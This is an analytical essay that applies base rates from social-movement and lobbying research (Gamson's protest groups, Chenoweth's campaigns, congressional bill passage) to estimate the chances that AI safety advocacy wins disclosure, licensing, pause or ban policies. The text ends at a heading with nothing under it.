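# Base rates from social movement outcomes for the success of AI safety advocacy

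## What does it mean to give a movement a base rate?

A social movement is sustained collective action by people outside the centres of power who seek political or social change. Campaigners for the vote, for workers' rights, for clean air and against nuclear weapons have all won some but not all of their demands, and social scientists have spent about fifty years trying to count the wins. AI safety advocacy consists of organised efforts to win laws, treaties or company commitments that reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, through lobbying, litigation, elections, public campaigns or protest. People who give money or years to this work want to know its chances of success, and they look to older movements because its own history is short.

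A base rate is the share of cases in a defined group, called the reference class, that had a given outcome. Suppose residents of a city have submitted 40 petitions for pedestrian crossings, and the council has built ten of them. The 40 petitions are the reference class, and the base rate is 25%. The resident starting the 41st petition lives on a dangerous street and has a neighbour who knows a councillor. Both facts may matter, but they were probably true of most earlier petitioners too. A forecaster therefore starts at 25% and adjusts only as far as the details justify.

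### The outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) argued for this order of work. They distinguished case data (evidence about the particular problem) from base-rate data (knowledge of how similar problems turned out). People lean on case data even when it is thin. One result is that planners underestimate how long a project will take, even when they have a long history of missing their own deadlines. Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy.

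Part of the reason is arithmetic. Even when each setback is unlikely, the chance of at least one can be large. If a bill has to clear ten independent hurdles and has a 95% chance at each, its chance of clearing them all is about 60%. An organiser who looks at the hurdles one by one will feel more confident than that.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Team members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He said that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. He had known all of this when he wrote down his own guess. The team finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum. The expert's guess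 took the inside view, which looks at the plan and its parts, while his later answer took the outside view, which looks at what happened to comparable plans.

That is one anecdote, and the expert drew his comparison cases from memory. Flyvbjerg has more evidence from construction. He reports that cost forecasts for rail projects were off by 44.7% on average and had not improved in 70 years. His remedy is reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but similar enough to the new one for a fair comparison, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project within it.

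Case details still count, in proportion to how well such details have predicted outcomes before. Kahneman and Tversky advised placing the forecast between the class average and one's own estimate. As a formula:

forecast = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r measures how well estimates of this sort have predicted outcomes, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect). Suppose campaigns of some type took 12 years on average, an organiser expects to need four, and r is 0.25. The forecast is then 12 + 0.25 × (4 − 12), or ten years.

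Flyvbjerg concedes that a reference class is harder to choose for an unfamiliar technology, and that the outside view can miss outcomes with no precedent. Kahneman and Tversky thought some problems nearly unique, such as predicting the date of a cure for leukaemia. Even in project planning, where the method has spread, *Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, finds open questions about its validity and limits. But a forecaster can often rephrase the question so that past cases are easier to compare. For example, the percentage cost overruns of unrelated inventions are easier to compare than their costs. Similarly, a forecaster who has no record of governments banning superintelligence can use legislatures' long record of deciding whether to restrict a rich industry over its objections.

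### One movement, several rates

Rail projects are easy to count because each has one budget and an opening day. Movements have no such obvious unit, and the American campaign for women's suffrage shows how much the choice of unit matters. According to Ballotpedia's *State women's suffrage ballot measures*, male voters in 30 states decided 54 measures for full suffrage, and approved 15, between 1867 and August 1920, when the Nineteenth Amendment gave women the vote nationally. A wider tally by the suffragists Carrie Chapman Catt and Nettie Rogers Shuler, reproduced in Clio Visualizing History's *Any good Suffragist the morning after*, includes 56 referendum campaigns, 480 campaigns to make legislatures put the question to voters, and 19 campaigns with 19 successive Congresses.

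| Unit | Wins | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The national movement | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| A state that held at least one vote | 15 | 30 | 50% |
| A single ballot measure | 15 | 54 | 28% |
| A state's first ballot measure | 6 | 30 | 20% |
| A campaign with one Congress | 1 | 19 | 5% |

All five rows describe the same struggle. A donor deciding whether to pay for one referendum needs the 28%, or the 20% if the state has never voted on the question before. Someone asking whether persistence helps will care more that nine of the 15 states that passed a referendum had rejected it at first, and that Oregon and South Dakota passed it only on the sixth try.

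The base rate also depends on when it is measured. By the end of 1888, 21 years after the first vote in Kansas, suffragists had lost all seven measures. By the end of 1909 they had won four of 21, and none since Idaho in 1896. From 1910 on they won 11 of 33. A forecaster in 1909 who took 19% as the rate per vote would have described the past correctly but underestimated the next decade. Suffragists could still use a victory that came 53 years after the Kansas vote, but campaigners who expect dangerous AI systems within five or ten years would have to count a victory that slow as a loss.

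### What counts as winning

The sociologist William Gamson's study of American protest groups is the field's starting point. Its unit of analysis is the "challenging group", a single organisation that mobilises people to demand change from an opponent. Gamson scored each group on two outcomes. "New advantages" measured whether the group achieved its main goals, and "acceptance" measured whether its opponents came to treat it as a legitimate spokesman for the people it claimed to represent.

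Suh (2012), in *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond*, explains that Gamson used "preemption" for gains without acceptance and "cooptation" for acceptance without gains. An AI company that gave campaigners seats on an advisory board but changed nothing else would be coopting them. A legislature that passed their testing rule but refused to meet them would be preempting them, which the campaigners might well prefer to cooptation.

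Gamson's measure of new advantages suits a movement with a single clear goal, such as the vote, but works poorly for ambitious ones. In the 1930s the Townsend movement demanded $200 a month for every American aged sixty or older. It never won that pension, but according to the textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, it influenced the passage of the Social Security Act of 1935, which brought substantial gains to the elderly. Cases like this led later scholars to look instead at collective benefits, which Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) describe in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* as gains that reach the whole group a movement speaks for, including people who never took part. This standard is fairer to the Townsend movement, but it is also looser. Large movements that win nothing by it must be rare, so a base rate built on it will be higher than one built on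 stated goals.

Partial wins raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Anastas's *Timeline and Map of Woman Suffrage Legislation State by State 1838-1919* tracks 249 measures, far more than the 54 statewide votes, because it includes bills in legislatures and partial rights. Many states let women vote only for school boards, or only in municipal or presidential elections, and anyone computing a success rate has to decide whether to count each of these as a win.

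Researchers also split a law's path into four stages, and Amenta and colleagues set them out as follows:

- agenda setting, when legislators take up the issue;
- content, when they decide what the bill will require;
- passage, when they vote;
- implementation, when officials put the law into effect.

Losses compound across stages. If half of all demands survived each of four stages, only one in sixteen would end as a working rule, but a researcher who stopped counting at the agenda would report 50% for the same demands. Movements also seem to have less influence as a bill advances. King, Cornwall and Dahlin (2005), in *Winning Woman Suffrage One Step at a Time*, found that state legislators responded to suffragists by taking up the issue, but that differences in the movement's tactics and organisation mattered less once bills came to a vote. They attribute this to the rules getting stricter,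 and the stakes for legislators higher, at each stage.

On any of these definitions, a base rate counts outcomes without identifying what caused them. A campaign's counterfactual effect is the probability of the outcome with the campaign minus the probability without it, and this can be near zero even for a movement that got everything it wanted. Suh cites work by Sarah Soule and colleagues on the United States from 1956 to 1979, which found that legislators' support for women's issues rose along with the women's movement, but that the growing number of women in paid work accounted for the link.

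### A ladder of AI demands

AI safety advocates make very different demands, and it helps to rank them by how much the people who have to agree would give up. Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental work.

| Demand | What it would require | Who has to agree | Past cases of a similar kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rules | Developers publish safety plans and report accidents | One legislature, or the companies themselves | Product labels, pollution reporting |
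| Mandatory testing | Developers test systems for dangerous abilities before release | One legislature, plus a body that can judge the tests | Drug trials, crash tests |
| Licensing | Developers need a permit, which the state can refuse | One legislature, plus a regulator willing to say no | Nuclear plants, airlines |
| National pause | Every developer in a country stops training stronger systems | A government willing to let foreign rivals continue | Moratoriums on nuclear power |
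| International ban on superintelligence | Nobody anywhere builds it | Every state able to build it, plus inspectors | Arms-control treaties |

No single rate fits all five rows, because the opposition differs between them. Amenta and colleagues list the kinds of policy that movements have found hardest to change: those tied to a country's main political divisions, those with large political or material resources at stake, military matters, and questions on which public opinion is very strong. A disclosure rule can avoid most of these. A national pause would put a lot of money at stake, and an international ban would add military rivalry. An average over all past campaigns would therefore be too low for disclosure and too high for a ban, probably by a wide margin in both cases.

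The number of parties also matters. Suppose a ban needs three governments and each has a 40% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all three agree is 6.4%. If each will sign only when the others do, the joint chance could be anything up to 40%. We can't tell from rates for domestic laws which case is closer to the truth. The lower rows of the table also have few precedents, so the statistics are least reliable for the demands with the most at stake.

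The base rate also depends on how success is defined. If a group demanded a ban and got a disclosure law, a researcher using Gamson's criterion of new advantages would record a failure, while one using the criterion of collective benefits would record a success.

### Missing cases and rival classes

Selection on success means choosing cases because they succeeded or became famous, which inflates the apparent success rate. The research on movements has this fault. Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles published in leading sociology journals between 2001 and 2009, covering 54 movements or organisations. All but four had at least one positive link to a political outcome. But 31 of the 54 came from five families of movements, all among the six that *The New York Times* covered most in the twentieth century. Only three of the 24 analyses of labour, Black civil rights and feminism found weak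 influence or none. Of the 30 analyses of other movements, 13 found weak influence, none or, in one case, a negative effect.

The same scholars count 34 major movement families in the United States. As a rough correction, we can weight the three most famous families at three in 34, instead of the 24 in 54 they have in the articles. This raises the share of disappointing results from 30% to about 41%. That figure is still too low, since the less famous movements in the sample had also attracted sociologists' attention.

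Other movements never form. *Movement Emergence and Success* followed 20 communities where someone had proposed a risky project, the sort of place where scholars expect protest. Only one produced a movement, and 24 of the 28 protests took place there. For AI safety advocacy, leaving out movements that never formed is less serious than the bias towards famous ones. AI safety organisations already exist, so the right comparison is with all movements that got as far as organising, including those now forgotten.

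Even with complete records, a forecaster would face the reference class problem, which is that one case belongs to many classes with different rates. Suppose the city council granted six of the eight petitions for crossings near schools, but only one of the ten on bus routes. The new petition concerns a school on a bus route, so its chance is 75% judged by the school petitions, 10% by the bus-route petitions and 25% by the whole list. There may be only one past petition that matches it on both counts, or none. A wider class gives a more reliable rate because it has more cases, but those cases are less similar to the new one. Kahneman and Tversky described this trade-off in predicting book sales, where a publisher can compare a new novel with the author's other books, with books on the same topic or with hardcover novels in general.

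More data does not solve the reference class problem for a single forecast. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A bill to license AI developers is an individual case. It is a safety bill, a bill that a wealthy industry may fight, and a bill about a technology with military uses, and each description points to a different set of precedents. Choosing among them requires an argument about which features made the earlier bills pass or fail. It is safer to make that argument before looking up the rates, and to report the range of rates if the argument supports more than one class.

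## How often have movements won, and what set the winners apart?

William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) examines 53 groups drawn at random from a list of hundreds that had challenged some opponent in the United States between 1800 and 1945. Most research on movements begins with one the researcher has already heard of, but random selection gave obscure groups that failed the same chance of inclusion as famous ones that succeeded, provided they had left enough of a record to get onto the list. Fuller (2005), in *What Works?*, reports that 26 of the 53 groups (49%) won most or all of the new advantages they sought.

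Gamson's two measures, new advantages and acceptance, combine into four outcomes. A group that achieved both had a "full response", one that gained only new advantages had "preemption", one that gained only acceptance had "cooptation", and one that achieved neither had "collapse". The 26 winners therefore had either a full response or preemption, and the other 27 groups had either cooptation or collapse. According to Marco Giugni's 1994 working paper *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, which shares its title with the textbook chapter, Gamson made little use of these four categories when he looked for causes and mostly analysed acceptance and new advantages separately.

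With only 53 groups, sampling error alone gives the 49% a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 62%. The sociologist Zelditch pointed out that the cases are not independent, since one group's success may depend on what happened to another in the sample. This makes the true margin wider. He and Goldstone, another sociologist, also objected to the large number of trade unions. A union can stop production until the employer gives in, which an AI safety group can't do unless many of the developers' own engineers join it. The sample also ends in 1945, before the United States had regulators for nuclear power, pollution or car safety.

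### What Gamson's winners had in common

*Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) lists the traits that went with success. Groups with a single demand did better than groups with several. Groups that offered selective incentives, benefits that only members receive, such as strike pay, also did better. Winners also tended to be centralised and bureaucratic, and to avoid splitting into factions.

*What explains the success or failure of particular social movements?* (2024), a student essay that takes its figures from Gamson's book, reports that 75% of the groups that were both centralised and bureaucratic won new advantages, against 15% of those that were neither. But some of this gap may exist because success made groups more organised. A winning group attracts money and members, and needs staff and rules to handle them, while a losing group has more to quarrel about. Gamson compared traits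 and outcomes two at a time, which can't separate the effect of organisation on success from the reverse.

Piven and Cloward drew nearly the opposite lesson from movements of the poor. They argued that such movements win by disruption (withholding work, rent or obedience) and that building a strong organisation gets in the way. They also thought that governments usually withdraw their concessions once the turmoil subsides.

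Groups that wanted to displace their opponent usually lost, and did worse than groups that wanted the opponent to behave differently. In Fuller's example, some labour organisations won the concessions they asked employers for, but the early groups that wanted workers to take over the companies failed. Demands on AI developers vary in the same way. A developer that has to test its systems can stay in business, but a company whose main purpose is to build superintelligence would lose that purpose under a ban, and might fight as hard as an employer facing expropriation.

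Gamson found, surprisingly, that groups using violence, or disruptive tactics in general, won more often. The student essay advises caution about the violence result because only six groups used violence, and they used it against much weaker targets and as a minor addition to peaceful tactics. Those groups may well have been winning already. Research on strikes is inconsistent. Giugni cites one study in which violent strikes in Italy between 1878 and 1903 succeeded less often than peaceful ones, another that found little sign that violence helped American unions, and a third that found a positive link between violence and success in France.

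Disruption need not be violent, and Fuller concludes that it helps when the target has ignored milder tactics. She cites Cress and Snow's study of homeless people's organisations in American cities. Some successful organisations used disruption and had allies on the city council, while others succeeded without disruption in cities that already had an agency dealing with homelessness. Where an organisation had both the allies and the agency, its choice of tactics made no difference.

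### Four reanalyses of the same 53 groups

Gamson printed his data in the book, so others could check his conclusions. Steedly and Foley (1979) reanalyzed the data in *The success of protest groups*, using multivariate methods, which estimate the weight of each trait while holding the others constant. They ranked not trying to displace the opponent first, followed by the number of alliances, the absence of factions, specific and limited goals, and willingness to use sanctions against the opponent. Violence added little to their predictions. Their models accounted for most of the variation in success, but with 53 groups and many traits, a model can easily fit accidents of the sample, so a fair test would need a second sample.

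According to Giugni, Mirowsky and Ross (1981) found that success depended more on factors under the protest group's control, above all its beliefs and goals, than on third parties or the situation. Frey and colleagues (1992) analyzed Gamson's original data, a version with changes Goldstone had suggested, and a version with their own changes. They again found that groups that sought to displace their opponents or were split into factions were less likely to win new advantages.

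Goldstone (1980) disagreed with nearly all of this. According to Giugni's *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, he found that organisation and tactics had no effect on success, and that the timing of the wins fitted a chance process, in which a group has some probability of winning in any given year, whatever its structure or methods. According to the student essay, this probability almost exactly matched the yearly probability of broad social upheaval, and the wins clustered in such periods. If Goldstone is right, groups win when a national crisis shakes the political system, and their main task is to survive until then.

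Goldstone's model could produce Gamson's gap between 75% and 15% if, for example, every group had a 5% chance of winning each year. A group that lasted three years would then have a 14% chance overall, and a group that lasted 27 years would have a 75% chance. If bureaucracy helps groups survive, bureaucratic groups would win more often, even with no better odds in any given year. Bureaucracy would still be worth having, but its benefit would take years to appear.

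Gamson, Goldstone and others later argued about this in print, mostly over method. Three of the four reanalyses support Gamson at least in part, but all of them use the same 53 groups, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across three new samples would be. The reanalysis by Frey and colleagues is the most useful because it took Goldstone's objections to the data into account. Gamson's finding against displacement goals has the best support of any of his findings. His finding on bureaucracy has less support, and bureaucracy is not among the five leading predictors that Steedly and Foley identified.

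Later scholars largely stopped looking for traits that always help a movement. Amenta and colleagues point out that what helps a movement recruit can hinder it when it tries to influence a bill. In 1934 the Townsend movement quickly signed up nearly a million people, but its representatives could not explain its case coherently to Congress. Its recruiters were often at odds with its lobbyists and electoral strategists, who had too few staff. The promise of $200 a month had attracted elderly members, but opponents used it to reduce public support for the movement's own bill, which offered more modest pensions. An AI safety group could run into similar trouble if it recruits by warning of human extinction and then asks legislators for a reporting rule.

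A movement can divide the work among organisations. Amenta and colleagues cite research linking the civil rights movement's political influence to its many organisations with different tactics. This is compatible with Gamson's finding on factions, because he looked at splits within a group. People who run separate organisations can each do what they are good at, which puts them in a better position than people fighting over one budget and one name.

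### Campaigns to remove governments

A much larger dataset covers maximalist campaigns, which are mass campaigns to remove a government or win territorial independence. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counts 628 of them between 1900 and 2019. Of these, 325 relied overwhelmingly on nonviolent methods such as protests and strikes, and 303 involved organised armed resistance. Among the 565 campaigns that had finished by the end of the period, about 51% of the nonviolent ones succeeded outright, 16% had limited success and 33% failed. For the violent campaigns, the figures were 26%, 12% and 61%.

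A campaign counts as a success if it caused the government to fall or the territory to become independent within a year of the campaign's peak. This rule makes very different countries comparable, but it ignores much of what people want from a revolution. Ukraine's campaign counts as a success because it forced out President Viktor Yanukovych in February 2014, even though Russia then seized Crimea and fuelled a war in the east. A campaign that won three years after its peak would count as a failure. Chenoweth acknowledges that scholars contest the definition.

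The word "because" also requires a judgement about causes. Giugni discusses the East German protests of 1989. In January a march in Leipzig drew 150 to 200 people, and from mid-October the weekly marches drew 110,000 to 450,000. He thinks the demonstrators clearly helped to bring about the new order, but he doubts they would have achieved so much, or gathered in such numbers, without Gorbachev's reforms and the cracks in the alliance of Communist states. To code this case as a success, someone has to judge, without a formula, that the crowds deserve enough credit to justify the "because".

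Researchers also count only campaigns that have reached a certain size. NAVCO 2.1, a related dataset of 384 campaigns between 1945 and 2013, requires at least 1,000 participants in at least one year and coherent organisations that link a campaign's activities over time (Holmberg 2023, *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts*). Groups that police broke up before they could grow are missing from the data. A success rate calculated under these rules applies to campaigns that have already grown, and the chance for a group just starting out must be lower.

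This probably helps explain an apparent conflict with Gamson. Removing a government is clearly a displacement goal, and such goals were associated with failure among his American groups, yet half of the nonviolent maximalist campaigns won. Gamson's sample had no similar size threshold. His revolutionaries also faced a stable elected government, while many of Chenoweth's campaigns faced dictators or colonial powers.

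The 51% success rate is a poor starting point for AI safety advocacy. It comes from maximalist campaigns, such as those to remove a government, whereas advocates of AI regulation ask governments to act. Chenoweth notes that thousands of campaigns over the same period pursued other goals, including labour rights, environmental justice and policy changes. The published rates cover maximalist campaigns because there are fewer of them and figures for them are widely available.

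### The 3.5% rule

Campaigners of all kinds quote Chenoweth's "3.5% rule", the observation that no government had survived a campaign whose peak participation reached 3.5% of the population. The rule has at least two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011.

Few campaigns reach 3.5% of the population, which in the United States would be roughly 12 million people. Chenoweth puts average peak participation at about 2% in the 1980s, 2.7% in the 1990s and only 1.3% since 2010. People are also more willing to join a protest when the government already looks weak, so very large crowds may partly reflect that a campaign was likely to succeed anyway. Even if the 3.5% rule were exact, it would apply to removing rulers, so it gives no reason to think that a legislature will license AI developers once 12 million people have marched for it. Legislatures also pass many laws that nobody has marched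 for.

### Why success rates fell

The long-run averages obscure a sharp decline in success rates. From the 1960s until about 2010, more than 40% of nonviolent maximalist campaigns succeeded, and in the 1990s the rate reached 65%. Since 2010, according to Chenoweth, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and 8% of violent ones have succeeded. The rate fell even as activists launched more nonviolent campaigns, with at least 96 between 2010 and 2019, compared with a previous record of 60 in a decade.

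Chenoweth considers three external explanations. Surviving regimes may be more entrenched, governments may have learned how to divide and infiltrate movements, and the United States may have become less willing to press other governments on human rights. Chenoweth accepts that governments may have learned, but finds little historical support for the other two explanations. Observers often call a regime immovable until protesters bring it down, as they did Omar al-Bashir's in Sudan in 2019, and then decide that it was weak all along. The United States also has a long history of helping autocrats into power.

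Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the campaigns. They have become smaller, and they rely too much on street demonstrations and too little on general strikes and other forms of noncooperation that hurt opponents more. Organising through social media makes it easy to gather a crowd at short notice, but the crowd may have no organisation that can plan or negotiate, and the authorities can monitor it more easily. Violent fringes have also become more common, appearing in more than half of nonviolent movements in the 2010s, up from 30–35% in earlier decades. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) found that large nonviolent campaigns often succeed despite a violent fringe but seldom because of one.

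Holmberg, then a graduate student at Uppsala University, tested part of this account by comparing campaigns from 1945–1999 with campaigns from 2000–2013. In the later period, mobilisation was lower and campaigns were worse at using leverage, which means exploiting what the opponent depends on, such as the loyalty of soldiers or the support of foreign allies. Both results fit Chenoweth's explanation. But Holmberg lacked the data to test the effects of social media or of relying on demonstrations, and the dataset ends in 2013, so it misses most of the decade with the lowest success rates.

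A change in the mix of campaigns could also have lowered the rate. If campaigns become easier to start, more weak ones will start. Suppose 60 strong campaigns win half the time, and 36 weaker ones win only three times in total. The success rate for all 96 is then 34%, even though the strong campaigns win as often as before. The fall in average size is consistent with this. If this is the main explanation, the recent rate is too pessimistic for a well-organised campaign and too optimistic for one with little organisation beyond an online call to protest.

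Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, where Chenoweth works, has more recently reported that mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated in about 90% of cases since 2010. This seems hard to reconcile with a success rate of about a third, and the Lab gives the figure without listing the cases or defining defeat.

The extra years can't account for the whole difference. If a third of campaigns won in the 2010s and every campaign since 2019 failed, the rate for the whole period would fall to 10% only if more than twice as many campaigns finished since 2019 as in the 2010s. And some protesters did drive out their leaders after 2019, in Sri Lanka in 2022 and Bangladesh in 2024. So the two figures probably measure different things. Chenoweth includes campaigns for independence and counts the fall of a ruler as success. A movement for democracy can bring down a ruler without getting democracy,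 as in Egypt, where protesters removed Hosni Mubarak in 2011 and the army took power two years later. The Lab may also have counted limited successes as defeats.

On this reading, about a third of nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s achieved their immediate aim, and far fewer got the kind of government they wanted. Campaigners for AI laws face a similar gap between getting one passed and having a regulator still enforce it five years later.

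### Do movements usually make a difference?

The rates so far show how often movements got what they asked for, but they might sometimes have got it anyway. Amenta and colleagues describe wide disagreement about whether movements generally cause political change. Baumgartner and Mahoney, along with Piven, argue that movements are generally effective and account for most important political change. Skocpol, as well as Burstein and Sausner, think movements rarely have much influence, and have little compared with other political actors and institutions.

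Both sides could be right about different quantities. Imagine 1,000 protest organisations active over a century in which a country passes 25 major laws. Suppose 15 of those laws would have failed without protest, each depending on a different organisation. Movements then caused most of the major laws, yet 98.5% of the organisations caused none. A historian explaining the laws would stress the power of protest, but a donor choosing among new organisations, with no way of telling which will matter, would start by giving each a 1.5% chance of causing a major law.

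In published research, movements usually appear to have some influence. Amenta and colleagues reviewed 54 cases and judged the movement's influence strong in 18, moderate in 20 and weak in 12. They found no influence in three cases and a negative effect in one. Researchers had tried to rule out other causes in 45 of the cases, either statistically or by comparing carefully chosen cases. But in 47 of the 50 cases with a positive effect, that effect depended on something else, such as a favourable political alignment.

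Famous movements dominate this sample, as explained earlier. Collecting more studies of them would not settle the dispute, because the conditions that help a movement grow, such as a sympathetic public and a friendly governing party, also make the laws it wants easier to pass. Researchers can control for some of these conditions but seldom for all. If they study only movements that became large, they also learn little about the many that faced worse conditions and stayed small.

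The choice of laws causes a similar problem. Researchers looked at one specific policy in 40 of the 54 cases, and at several or all of the laws on the movement's main issue in only ten. If a movement wanted 20 laws and influenced one, a study of that one law will find that the movement mattered. Comparing movements with other causes of political change would require many years of data on many movements, issues and countries. Governments and international bodies collect such data on economies and political parties, but hardly any on movements outside organised labour.

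Some studies have broader designs, such as Gamson's random sample. Skocpol examined the 58 largest American civic membership associations, about half of them movement organisations, and found that those with active local members across the country had influence. That result is useful to anyone planning a national organisation, but selecting the largest associations creates the same bias towards size.

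A group's gains may have little to do with how hard it campaigned. Amenta and colleagues cite work by Skrentny on the US Labor Department's affirmative action regulations. Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians benefited from the rules, although the organisations representing them had made little effort to win them. White ethnic groups sought the same benefits but failed because of how policymakers perceived them. A tally of gains would therefore credit some organisations with benefits they hadn't worked hard for, and it wouldn't show that the white ethnic groups failed for reasons other than a lack of effort.

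Other null results come from active movements. Cornwall and colleagues found that the suffrage movement had no effect in the states where it was mobilised, and argued that conditions there made it easier to organise than to have influence. Giugni found that antiwar movements had no influence on military spending, and thought the prominence of foreign policy limited what they could achieve.

Gamson's 49% is the closest of these rates for an AI safety organisation because it covers groups of varying fame and measures success by the goals they set for themselves. It is only a rough guide, since the data are old and include many unions. It also counts groups that got what they wanted whether or not they caused it, so the share that made a difference must be smaller, unless groups that failed in their main goals often had large effects of other kinds. The studies behind the rates below define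 a case and choose which cases to include so differently that an average would be meaningless.

| Dataset | Unit | Sample | Success rate | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamson | One American protest group | 53 groups drawn at random, 1800–1945 | 49% won most or all of the new advantages they sought | Many trade unions; groups that left no trace are missing |
| Chenoweth, nonviolent | One mass campaign to remove a government or win independence | Nonviolent share of 565 finished campaigns, 1900–2019 | 51% overall; under 34% since 2010 | Small campaigns are missing; later reversals don't count |
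| Chenoweth, violent | The same, with organised armed resistance | Violent share of the same 565 campaigns | 26% overall; 8% since 2010 | Small campaigns are missing; later reversals don't count |
| Nonviolent Action Lab | One mass movement demanding democracy | Movements since 2010 | About 10% escaped defeat | No stated definition of defeat |
| Amenta and colleagues | One movement or organisation in a journal article | 54 cases in 45 articles, 2001–2009 | 70% had strong or moderate influence | Famous movements and single policies dominate |

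## How often does any proposed policy become law?

Most AI safety advocacy is ordinary lobbying for legislation, so policy proposals in general are a natural reference class. The simplest measure is the share of bills that become law. According to LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, members introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical two-year Congress, and about 300 (3%) become law. The rate was 7% in 1989–90, when 650 of 9,248 public bills became law, and under 2% in 2023–24, when 274 of more than 15,000 bills did.

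State legislatures pass a larger share of bills, very roughly a fifth, though the share varies greatly by state. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and the National Conference of State Legislatures counted around 100 AI measures adopted that year, a lower rate of about one in ten. Both totals include bills on topics such as deepfakes and government purchasing, so the rate for rules on the most advanced systems could be quite different.

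A campaigner who took 3% or 10% as the chance of success would probably be too pessimistic, because those rates count individual bills, which are a poor measure of whether a policy becomes law.

### Why so many bills fail

Many bills duplicate others, because a senator and a representative often introduce the same text in their two chambers, and a sponsor whose bill dies may introduce it again in the next Congress. Only one copy has to pass for the policy to become law. *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals* (Burstein, Froese and Bauldry, 2005) therefore groups identical or nearly identical bills, from one Congress or several, into a single "policy proposal". It uses a stratified random sample of 60 proposals from the 1989–90 Congress, whereas most earlier research had studied bills that passed or were controversial. Most of the 60 stayed on the agenda only briefly,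 which suggests that sponsors often drop an idea instead of pursuing it for decades.

Other bills fail, but their text becomes law as part of a different bill. Committee leaders and the majority party control most of the chances to pass a separate bill, so other members try to add their text to one that is already moving. LegBranch calls such provisions hitchhikers. Senators have to do this with tax bills because the Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House. A count of enacted bills treats the original bill as a failure even if its entire text became law this way.

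Legislators introduce some bills to show where they stand, without expecting them to pass. Members of the House, for example, keep proposing amendments to the US Constitution, though amending it is almost impossible. *Constitutional Amendment Proposals as Position-Taking Activity in the U.S. House of Representatives*, which covers 1979 to 2020, explains these proposals as an easy way for members to take a position. A sponsor could introduce a bill to ban superintelligence for the same reason.

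Duplicate and symbolic bills could together make the passage rate per bill one-tenth of the rate per serious proposal. Suppose that out of 1,000 bills, 500 are symbolic and nobody lobbies for them. The other 500 are 100 serious proposals, each introduced in five versions. If 30 of those proposals become law, each through one bill, then 3% of all bills pass, compared with 30% of serious proposals.

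### What happened to 98 lobbying issues

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) reports a figure for Washington close to that invented 30%. The researchers picked organisations at random from lobbying disclosure reports, giving more active organisations a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. The 98 issues ranged from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing facilities. The researchers used more than 300 interviews between 1999 and 2002 to establish who wanted what, then followed every issue for four years.

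| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Policy changed on 31% of the issues within two years and on 41% within four. The changes were usually large. One rule, for example, cut the permitted amount of sulphur in petrol by 90% at once. This pattern does not fit incrementalism, long the dominant theory of policymaking, which holds that policymakers proceed by small adjustments.

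Any one campaign has less than a 41% chance of success. On 22 of the issues, several groups wanted conflicting changes, so they could not all win. The team's statistical model gives a typical side seeking change a 24% chance of getting at least a modest one within two years, provided the president's administration isn't defending the existing policy. Lobbyists also avoid causes they consider hopeless, so the sample has few of those. On 67 of the 98 issues, lobbying began before the study did, so the four years it covered were often the middle of a longer fight.

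Some of the wins did not last. Labour unions spent years pushing for rules to protect workers in physically demanding jobs, and the Clinton administration issued them after the November 2000 election. Congress revoked them within months of the new president's inauguration, before they took effect.

### Money and the White House

Corporations, trade associations and professional associations in the study each spent an average of about $1 million on lobbying, while citizen groups spent less than a fifth of that. But the side with more resources won only 45% to 56% of the time, depending on which resource the team compared. Baumgartner told Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, that the whole team was shocked.

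This is partly because rich and poor organisations often lobbied together. For example, telephone companies paid for an entire campaign to abolish a 3% tax on phone calls and recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups to represent it publicly, but the campaign failed. Heavy spending by one side also provokes heavy spending by the other. As a result, only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance of resources.

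Those 19 issues are the most relevant for anyone facing the AI industry. Policy changed on one of the seven where the defenders of existing policy were much richer, and on five of the 12 where the side seeking change was much richer. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that the wealthy side tends to win when resources are unbalanced, but five in 12 is almost exactly the rate for all 98 issues. The figures fit better with the view that money helps to prevent change but doesn't help much to produce it, although the samples are too small to be sure.

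Citizen groups did fairly well against business. When they and allied unions or professional associations faced business alone, they won seven issues and lost nine. Unions did worse, losing nine of the 11 issues on which they opposed business. But most issues had businesses on both sides, as an AI safety proposal would if its advocates recruited some companies, perhaps insurers or a developer that already meets the proposed standard.

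The White House's position mattered more than money. Significant change followed within four years on eight of the 12 issues where the administration actively opposed the existing policy, compared with three of the 18 where it defended the policy. In the team's model, the typical challenger's chance of success over two years falls from 24% to 6% if the administration is on the other side. Members of Congress showed no comparable effect. Presidents may prefer to join fights they expect to win, so some of the administration's apparent effect could reflect their judgement about the odds. Even so, a forecaster should consider the president's position before comparing the number of lobbyists on each side.

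### Does it help if the public agrees?

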